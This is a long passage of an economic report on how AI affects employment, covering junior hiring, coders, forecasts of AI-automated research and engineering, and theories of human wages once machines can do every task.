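One explanation is that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, while experienced workers rely more on what they have learned through practice. A Dallas Fed analysis, summarised by the Atlanta Fed (2026), fits this view. It found that AI can most readily automate or assist with jobs made up of routine or easily codified tasks, which less experienced workers often do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower entry-level growth in occupations that depend on formal knowledge, but this pattern, too, is no longer clear once they allow for the share of graduates.

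Lorica (2026), in *AI and the Job Market*, reports that most of the fall in youth employment in South Korea since 2022 came in highly exposed industries, while employment of people in their fifties rose in many of the same industries. In Canada, people now find jobs in highly exposed work at a very different rate from jobs in unexposed work, and that difference has grown a lot, but rates of leaving jobs remain similar. Freelancers may have been affected sooner. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, found that demand on online labour platforms had fallen by 20 to 50 per cent for skills that AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work had grown.

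### Developers' jobs and vacancies

Crane and Soto used the Current Population Survey to study coders of all ages, who make up about 3.7 per cent of American workers. After November 2022, growth in coder employment slowed from 4.9 per cent a year to about 1 per cent.

Some of the weakness in coding employment could be due to slower growth in the industries that employ coders. To check, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had kept the same share of each industry's jobs. After ChatGPT's release, actual employment fell behind this benchmark by about 3 per cent a year more than it had before. Over three years that amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs.

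Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI put 500,000 people out of work. Many potential coders will have found jobs in other occupations, and some may now use their coding skills as managers. The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half of them were no longer clearly different from zero. They found no break in coders' average wages.

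According to ADP Research's payroll records, the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, although coder employment in the household survey had grown strongly over most of that time. The two sources cover different employers and count different people as developers, which could explain much of the gap.

Developer vacancies on the jobs website Indeed fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023. They were mostly flat from 2024 and had risen slightly by March 2026. The Economist's estimate of 730,000 extra technical jobs since 2022 can be consistent with the slowdown among coders, because the magazine compares technical staff with other professionals and counts engineers, most of whom Crane and Soto leave out.

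Neither side's prediction about the number of jobs has clearly come true. AI has not caused developer employment to collapse, and cheaper coding has not restored its earlier growth.

### Interest rates and over-hiring

Iscenko and Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, instead attribute the weak hiring of young people to the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. Rates had risen by more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

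Their main argument is about timing. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for large companies. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot by then.

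Exposed occupations may also be especially sensitive to interest rates. About 38 per cent of the most exposed workers are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2 per cent of the least exposed.

Iscenko and Millet add that a general hiring freeze looks like one aimed at young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because as many workers age into them as age out. Advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which is consistent with a general freeze.

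Swedish data support the view that vacancies began to fall before ChatGPT's release. ProMarket reports that job advertisements there began to fall in April 2022, just after the central bank first raised rates. They fell about 12 per cent further in highly exposed occupations than in others, with no clear additional drop after ChatGPT. But an occupation's exposure to AI was unrelated to its sensitivity to interest rates, which weakens the argument that exposure is only a stand-in for that sensitivity.

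Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to rates. The gap for young workers narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains another part of the decline. In the payroll records, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. Crane and Soto found that total employment in coder-heavy industries is close to its pre-pandemic trend, but this does not explain why those industries now employ fewer coders relative to their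 other staff.

A change in American tax law also made developers more expensive from 2022 by requiring firms to deduct research costs, including many software salaries, over several years. Crane and Soto found little agreement about its effect. Their result also holds in industries with few coders, where the tax change should matter less.

The fall in vacancies in 2022 came too early for AI to be a likely cause, and interest rates and over-hiring explain it well. They explain the later decline less convincingly, because the shortfall among coders grew mainly from the middle of 2024 and the payroll gap widened between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI is a more plausible cause of this later decline. But these studies mostly compare occupations, and none of them has direct evidence of firms deciding not to hire someone because AI could do the job.

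### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, studied what happens inside firms that buy AI. Two of them work at Ramp, which processes companies' card and bill payments and can see what its customers pay AI suppliers. The third works at Revelio Labs, which estimates firms' staff numbers from online career profiles. They matched the two companies' data for 21,559 American firms, 5,633 of which had begun paying for AI regularly.

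They compared each adopter with firms that had not yet started spending on AI but later spent similar amounts. Over the two years after adoption, the heaviest spenders, which initially averaged about $34 per employee a month, had 10.2 per cent more staff and 12 per cent more entry-level staff than the comparison firms. Lighter spenders, which averaged less than $3, showed no clear change.

Long (2026), in *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs*, takes this as strong evidence that AI complements workers instead of replacing them. Long writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants faster adoption. The study is evidence against the idea that every firm using AI heavily cuts junior staff, but it cannot show how AI affects employment as a whole.

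Firms that adopted AI were often already growing. In the year before adoption, the typical heavy AI spender's staff grew by 8.9 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent at firms that never adopted. Comparing early adopters with later ones removes much of this difference. But a start-up may begin buying AI in the same month it raises money to hire. Heavy spenders' headcount also differed from that of the comparison firms in three of the eleven months tested before adoption.

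The gains were also clear only in the information sector, which includes many software, internet and media firms. The 1,664 heavy spenders averaged about 27 employees, so 10.2 per cent growth at all of them would add only about 4,500 jobs. Some of those jobs may have replaced jobs at rivals that lost customers. Firms in the payroll study tend to be much larger, so small, growing firms may be hiring juniors while established employers hire fewer. Esposito and Zhang similarly found that new firms created most of the jobs of the computer age.

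### Where experienced workers come from

Even a modest fall in junior hiring could mean fewer experienced workers later, because people gain experience by doing junior work. Lorica and others worry that AI will take away this work.

1. Junior staff develop judgment by doing routine work alongside experienced colleagues.
2. AI can do much of that routine work more cheaply.
3. Employers therefore hire fewer juniors, and each can hope to recruit experienced people whom another firm has trained.
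4. Years later there are too few experienced people, even if demand for them has grown.

The damage would take a long time to appear. Suppose 100 people enter a profession each year, become senior after ten years and then work for another thirty. There are 3,000 senior people. If the yearly intake drops to 81, the number of seniors stays the same for ten years. After twenty years it is 2,810, about 6 per cent lower, and it keeps falling for another twenty. So the lack of a shortfall among experienced workers in today's payroll records is only weak evidence against the argument.

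The payroll study supports the third step, but the Ramp study gives mixed evidence. The entry-level share of staff rose by 1.1 percentage points at heavy spenders and fell by 0.5 points at light ones. Employers might respond to an expected shortage by training people differently. According to Lorica, the accounting firm EY is trying longer residencies that move beginners more quickly to real projects and work that requires judgment. AI could also speed up learning, or it could take over senior work too, in which case a shortage of senior people would matter less.

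Radiology shows the risk of acting too early on a forecast. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. AI tools now measure organs, flag urgent scans and help draft reports, but the United States has a shortage of radiologists that their professional body calls a crisis. The shortage would be worse if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice.

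### A stalled job market and near-zero averages

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, but hiring had stalled. In the payroll records, rates of hiring and of leaving jobs have both fallen since 2022 in every age group, in both exposed and unexposed work. People with jobs mostly keep them, so the unemployment rate stays low, but people looking for a first job have fewer openings. Young people without degrees are also affected. In figures that Iscenko and Millet cited in January 2026, unemployment was 4.8 per cent among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 and 7.4 per cent among everyone in that age group.

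Studies of the whole workforce have found little or no effect of AI. Iscenko and Millet cite a 2025 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab that found no clear break in American employment trends after ChatGPT's release. They also cite a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that effects on pay and hours were very close to zero and that workplaces that adopted AI did not create or cut jobs at a different rate from others. Young people's employment fell in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI was not the cause.

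These results are consistent with AI having no effect on jobs, but also with an effect that is still small or confined to a few groups. Crane and Soto calculated that a 12 per cent loss among exposed young workers, an earlier estimate from the payroll study, would amount to about 475,000 jobs. That is less than 0.4 per cent of the 130 million private jobs in the United States, and spread over three years it would be hard to detect in national totals.

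Firms are also still learning to use AI. Kharazian and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys in which only 17 to 20 per cent of American firms used it between December 2025 and May 2026. If AI cuts employment by 10 per cent at firms that reorganise around it, and those firms employ 5 per cent of workers, total employment falls by 0.5 per cent. If firms employing half the workforce later reorganise with the same result, the fall becomes 5 per cent, before counting any jobs that the savings create elsewhere. The Danish study is good evidence that early chatbots had not displaced many people, but weaker evidence about later coding agents.

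The American Community Survey shows a 2-point gap for young workers, with a margin of error that runs from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. That range includes both no effect and a moderate loss, but excludes the 13-point gap in the payroll records for the same years.

Some evidence suggests that AI has had an effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell by about 19 per cent in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where people use it least. States that use a lot of AI differ in other ways, so a stronger test will come when employers start hiring again. A shortfall caused by the weak job market should then close, whereas one caused by AI should persist and grow as firms use AI for more of their work.

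## The argument that machines will do engineering and research

Employment figures for software developers show how far firms had replaced people with AI by 2026, but they cannot show who will do skilled work that does not exist yet. Pessimists' general argument is that people will do little of it because AI will learn the new work too.

1. New skilled jobs come from tasks that machines cannot yet do.
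2. AI can learn such tasks, including the design and improvement of machines.
3. AI learns a new task sooner than people can train for it, and then does it more cheaply.
4. New skilled jobs will therefore be few, or will not last long.

The argument starts from a position close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which defines new tasks as those where people have the advantage. But people can keep a task that machines are able to do if the machines cost more or if firms have better uses for the machines. The argument also requires that AI can learn nearly all new tasks, because if it could learn only half, the other half might still employ a great many people.

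The claim about speed matters as much as the claim about ability. Suppose one new occupation appears every year, and each takes three years to qualify for and then employs 10,000 people until machines take it over.

| Machines take over an occupation | People in new occupations at any time |
|---|---|
| 30 years after it appears | 270,000 |
| 8 years after it appears | 50,000 |
| 3 years after it appears | None |

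Inventors create new occupations at the same rate in all three cases. In practice, some people take up a new occupation before anyone teaches it, so even a short-lived one would employ a few people.

### Simon and Good in 1965

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He did not conclude that machines would take all the jobs, because employers would not necessarily use them for everything they could do. He expected people to keep an economic advantage in handling rough, irregular surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving, and in face-to-face services.

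I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

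Good's argument matters for jobs because people displaced by machines have often found work designing and repairing machines, as the loom repairers and pattern designers did in the invented economy. If AI designs the machines, displaced workers lose that option.

Good believed it was more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. He and Simon both got their dates wrong, and neither could measure how close machines were.

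### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, proposed such a measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models fail more often at tasks that take people longer. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though it may need only minutes to do them.

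The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

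Forecasters have found the trend hard to predict, with errors in both directions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes guessing in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had few tasks long enough to test the best models. Cotra, who had joined METR, now thought the January guess was much too low. November's figure was 27 hours, close to that guess, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

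### Mathematics

Mathematical research was a standard example of work that machines would learn to do last. In February 2026 the Fields medalist Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible case of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow quoted him on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) and did not disagree, but warned that things could change quickly. A few months earlier, Fortnow would have said that AI had not yet proved a new theorem, but that was no longer true.

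In October Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI produces a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove for 167 years. The work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had estimated that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050.

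Computer science also has examples, including some in which AI improves the machines that run it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers in 48 steps. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Google's AI models, cutting training time by about 1 per cent.

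These results are strong evidence that AI can do original, skilled research. They are weaker evidence that AI can do a mathematician's whole job, because Alpöge chose the problem and worked on it with the model.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies are the best place to look for Good's loop, because their researchers' job is to improve AI. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated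 AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

An AI "intern" can sometimes do several days' work, but OpenAI's own figures from November are mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help finished 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of the difficult coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

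METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

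### Learning sooner and more cheaply

The longest horizon was one hour in March 2025, and it reached 27 hours before a student who began a two-year master's degree that month would have finished. The horizon does not measure another advantage of AI, which is that it can be copied. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas each human engineer must be trained separately.

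How quickly AI takes over work depends on the kind of task. If AI, like earlier machines, needs people to first work out how to do a new task and judge the result, new work will still begin with people, and the argument depends on how many years they keep it.

The evidence on cost is less clear. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users of coding agents among AI researchers run up computing costs of as much as $23,000 a day. That is more than ten times the cost of a researcher paid $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day. The agents may also do more than ten people's work, and the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling fast. But AI is not necessarily cheaper than people at the frontier of research, where new skilled jobs are most likely to appear.

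### What young mathematicians expect

People may leave a skilled occupation before machines take it over. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), the MIT graduate students Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions.

Nearly 70 per cent of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the speed of AI's progress was draining their motivation for research. Of those who used AI in their work, more than half disliked using it, yet over 60 per cent paid for a subscription themselves. DeepTech reports that about 17 per cent of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, and attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

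Mathematicians chose whether to answer, and the worried ones may have been more likely to, so the true share across the field could be lower. The survey also measures intentions, and nobody yet knows how many will leave. On the other hand, all the answers came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), Romero treats the survey result as a sign of a dying field. If he is right, mathematics could lose its next generation whether or not AI can replace mathematicians, as radiology could have if students had followed Geoffrey Hinton's advice.

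### Checkable tasks and whole jobs

A common objection is that AI's best results come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can immediately tell success from failure. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

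METR's November tests support the objection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The economist Charles Jones makes a similar point about research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

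Real work also seems to be harder for models than test questions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies on models' horizons, the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time. The trend implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's staff experienced and 41 times as long as Google's staff did. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

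Pessimists can reply that these facts describe 2026 and may change. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, and a task that only experts could judge last year may have an automatic test next year. Firms can also redesign jobs so that agents do all the checkable work while a few people choose the goals and judge the results. That would preserve the most skilled part of the occupation, but perhaps for one person where there used to be ten. The objection is good evidence that AI will not immediately replace whole research jobs, but weaker evidence that there will be many of them.

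### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give a different reason why automated research might change less than people expect. They treat tasks as weak links, meaning that each is essential and no amount of one can make up for a shortage of another.

Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on thinking and half on experiments, and its output is 1 / (1/*T* + 1/*E*), where *T* is the amount of thinking and *E* is the amount of experimentation. If *T* and *E* are both 2, output is 1. If AI then makes thinking free and unlimited, 1/*T* falls to zero and output rises to 2, but it cannot rise further until the laboratory runs more experiments.

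This formula corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one half. In general, if AI makes tasks that account for a share *s* of costs infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and to all human cognitive work, which makes up about a third.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
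|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

They think a value of about 0.3 fits American history best. At that value, unlimited cognitive work would enlarge the economy by less than a fifth.

The gains could build up, because automated research produces better machines, which automate more research. Jones and Tonetti simulated this loop for two rates of technical progress.

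| | Machines improve as in American business overall | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines' improvement over people's | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

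An infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe anything real, but it shows how much the result depends on the chosen rate of automation. The economists based that rate on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks each industry had automated over the decades, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, the minimum lead in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

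Weak links keep people at work as long as machines cannot do some tasks, but those tasks need not be in engineering or research. Jones and Tonetti's examples include looking after a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and teaching kindergarten. Their model also leaves out new occupations, because its list of tasks is fixed and inventions only provide new ways of doing them.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thinks recent events weaken this objection. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he argues that Anthropic doubled its progress without running short of computing capacity for experiments, and that this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view. He accepts that a shortage could still appear later, and that some discoveries may require larger training runs, which adding researchers cannot replace. OpenAI expects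 bottlenecks to keep progress slower than its measures of activity suggest.

AI research is also a special case because its experiments run on computers. Someone testing a cancer drug has to wait to see whether patients recover, and a civil engineer has to wait for concrete to set. The weak-links objection is therefore stronger for medicine and most engineering than for software, where the evidence of faster research comes from.

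### Whether cheaper research needs more researchers

Optimists can apply the elasticity rule to research itself. If AI makes research much cheaper, governments and firms may buy so much more of it that they need more researchers. The world does not seem close to having enough. Ideas have become harder to find. A study by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found that the semiconductor industry needed 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips. Jones and Tonetti build this growing difficulty into their simulations.

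AI's discoveries may also create work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of code long. A computer has checked every line, but people don't yet understand why the proof works. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to move from producing theorems to interpreting what AI finds, repairing errors in the literature and passing on a shared understanding of the subject. They want universities to hire on the strength of talks, discussion and oral examinations rather than papers. This is a plausible description of new skilled work, but it is a proposal that somebody would have to pay for, and AI might become good at explaining its own proofs.

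The demand for people also depends on how much of the work they still do. OpenAI estimates that its researchers do one of every four days of work. If that were true of research generally, the world would have to do four times as much research to employ the same number of people. If machines did 99 of every 100 days of work, it would have to do a hundred times as much. Demand for research may grow a lot, but it seems unlikely to grow a hundredfold while hospitals, test sites and budgets stay about the same size.

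### How many people do research and engineering

Even a boom in human research could not absorb mass displacement, because few people work in research. In 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 3.4 per cent of American workers had computing and mathematical occupations, about 1.7 per cent worked in architecture and engineering, and about 0.9 per cent worked in the natural and social sciences. Together these groups made up 6 per cent of workers, or a little over 9 million people, and many of them maintain existing systems instead of inventing new ones.

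If AI took 10 million jobs elsewhere, the three groups would have to more than double in size to employ those people. Programming-heavy occupations grew by 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT. If all three groups grew that fast and lost none of their own work to machines, the expansion would take about fifteen years. Most of the newcomers would also have to earn a degree first.

Optimists' stronger claim is that research creates products and services that employ people with other skills, as the invention of the car created jobs for mechanics and driving instructors. They rarely claim that displaced cashiers will become physicists. Research could keep creating jobs outside research even if machines did all of it, provided that people still had the advantage in some of the resulting work. Fully automating research and engineering would directly remove at most 6 per cent of American jobs, which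 also limits the pessimists' case. The wider threat is that AI able to do research could also learn most other new skilled work.

### What experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists and others about a scenario very close to this one. In it, AI progresses very fast, and by 2030 it can shrink years of research into months or days and outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers. Economists on average gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, compared with 47 per cent for moderate progress and 39 per cent for slow progress. In the slow scenario, AI by 2030 can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.

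The survey closed in February 2026, and AI may already have passed its slow scenario in software. METR's November figure implies that AI succeeds at about half of tasks lasting more than three working days. METR's tasks are more clearly defined than a freelancer's, and the scenario also required AI to match people on cost and reliability, but slow progress would probably get a smaller share if the survey were repeated.

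Even in the fast scenario, the median economist did not expect skilled office work to vanish.

| Share of the American labour force | 2025 | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, very fast AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar work | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Care and service work | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| Skilled trades and industrial work | 13% | 11% | 8% |

The white-collar share of the labour force stays level, but the labour force is smaller. With 55 per cent of adults working or looking for work, instead of 62.6 per cent, white-collar workers would fall from about 13 to 11 in every 100 adults. The survey's estimate of the loss due to AI across all occupations is around 10 million jobs. This estimate comes from comparing the fast scenario with the slow one, so it leaves out any jobs that slow progress would also remove.

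Other groups were more pessimistic about office work. AI specialists expected its share to fall to 18 per cent under very fast progress, and forecasters with a record of accurate predictions expected 16 per cent.

Economists who doubted that powerful AI would quickly transform the economy most often cited slow adoption, as with electricity and computers. Some also cited shortages of energy and chips. Their forecasts for the fast scenario varied widely. Combined, they imply a range of about 45 to 65 per cent for labour force participation in 2050, with roughly a one in seven chance that it would fall below 45 per cent. The upper end is higher than today's rate, and the lower end would mean that tens of millions of Americans had left the workforce.

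## Human wages when machines can do every task

Even if the pessimists are right that AI will learn every task, including each new one as it appears, people could still have paid work. The computing capacity (compute) that such artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs for one job may be worth more in another. How much people's work would pay is harder to say.

### The doctor and the machine

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that comparative advantage could protect workers even from AGI. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than another producer would. Smith retells an old textbook example about a venture capitalist who types faster than anyone he could hire but still pays a slower secretary to type, so that he can spend the time making deals.

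Smith then compares an AI system with a human doctor. The table shows what each produces in an hour. The $50 for the doctor's other work is an invented figure, because Smith says only that this work would be worth much less than medicine.

| | Medical appointments | Electrical engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using one unit of compute | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human doctor | $200 | $50 |

The AI is better than the doctor at both medicine and engineering. But if a clinic replaced the doctor with AI, it would have to take a unit of compute away from engineering. Patients would gain $800 an hour, but engineering output would fall by $1,950 an hour even if the doctor moved into engineering, leaving the economy $1,150 an hour poorer. The doctor therefore keeps the job.

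This works because compute is limited and human labour does not use it. Smith argues that cheaper compute would not change the result, because more AI makes society richer, and richer people spend more, which raises the value of compute in its best uses. He imagines a society so rich that people happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a human doctor. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain. The outcome requires some limit on AI that does not also apply to people, such as a shortage of chips or legal limits on data centres.

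The $2,000 that a unit of compute earns in engineering may not last. Engineers tackle the most valuable problems first, so as compute becomes plentiful, another unit may add only $600. AI would then earn more in medicine, and as clinics began using it, the price of an appointment would fall until a unit of compute earned the same in both fields, say $500. The doctor does a fifth as much as the AI in an hour, so the doctor could still find work but would earn $100 an hour, half the old pay.

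### Horses

Comparative advantage ensures that a person's labour has some use, but not that it pays enough to live on. The forum post *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes that the principle does not predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. If a unit of compute in the doctor's example earned only $20, an hour of human medicine would be worth $4. A commenter in another forum debate, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, argues that if AI costs less than keeping a person alive, people's comparative advantage exists "only in theory".

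The economist Wassily Leontief made the same point by comparing workers to horses in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015). Leontief wrote that displaced workers need not find jobs in other industries, any more than displaced horses had to find other work. Farmers could have delayed the switch to tractors by feeding their horses less, but only for a while, because tractors kept improving and horses have to eat. He thought lower wages could likewise only postpone the replacement of workers.

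In their 2015 article *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. By 1960 only three million were left, although someone arguing in 1900 that new technology always creates more work for horses would have had sixty years of evidence.

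Leontief's warning, given soon after American unemployment had passed 10 per cent, has not come true so far. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, unemployment has mostly stayed far below that level since, and median real wages have not fallen. This counts against his timing, though machines in those decades could do only some of the work.

Smith takes the horse comparison seriously. He argues that horses lost out because they competed with motor vehicles for scarce resources, mainly city land and the time people spent looking after them. People and AI both need energy, and the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until others could not afford fuel or food. He thinks governments would step in before that happened. He also doubts that energy is what limits AI, since chip factories have become steadily more expensive to build while energy prices have changed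 little.

People also have ways to protect themselves that horses lacked. They can own the machines, or shares in the firms that own them. They can vote for taxes, payments or limits on automation. Alaskans, for example, voted by two to one to set up a fund that pays each eligible resident a share of the state's oil money. The payment was $1,884 in 2014. People can also revolt, and as consumers they may prefer to buy some services from other people.

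These advantages protect incomes better than they protect jobs, and they are unevenly spread. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. People with no assets and no wage have little to spend, so much of the population would depend mainly on politics for security.

### Essential and non-essential work

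Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Daron Acemoglu, has worked out what happens to wages if AGI arrives and compute keeps growing. The two main assumptions in *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) are that machines can do any kind of work with some finite amount of compute, including physical work by controlling equipment, and that the amount of compute grows without limit. Restrepo has been on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

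He divides work into two kinds. Essential or "bottleneck" work has to keep growing for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Non-essential or "supplementary" work can stay the same size while everything else grows. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics may be supplementary.

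In the model, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of essential work. Suppose the economy needs electricity and repairs, and AI produces the electricity while people do all the repairs.

1. Compute doubles, so the supply of electricity can double. The number of repairers stays the same.
2. Extra electricity is now worth little, because too few repairs are being done to go with it.
3. A little compute moved from electricity to repairs would therefore add more to output than it takes away.
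4. However much compute a repair takes, there is eventually enough of it to make the move worthwhile.

People may go on doing repairs alongside the machines, but they are no longer the only ones who can.

Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage because the principle does not require both sides to specialise completely, although many people take it to mean that AI and people should each specialise. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country may make both goods, and its costs then set their relative price. In this comparison, AGI is the large country. His result also counters Smith's argument, because compute does not stay in its most valuable use when other essential work holds the economy back.

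Machines may never take over some non-essential work, even though they could do it, because people already do it so cheaply that the compute is better used elsewhere. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports this as a finding about most jobs. Restrepo himself only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that machines may never take over much of today's work.

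### Why wages have a ceiling

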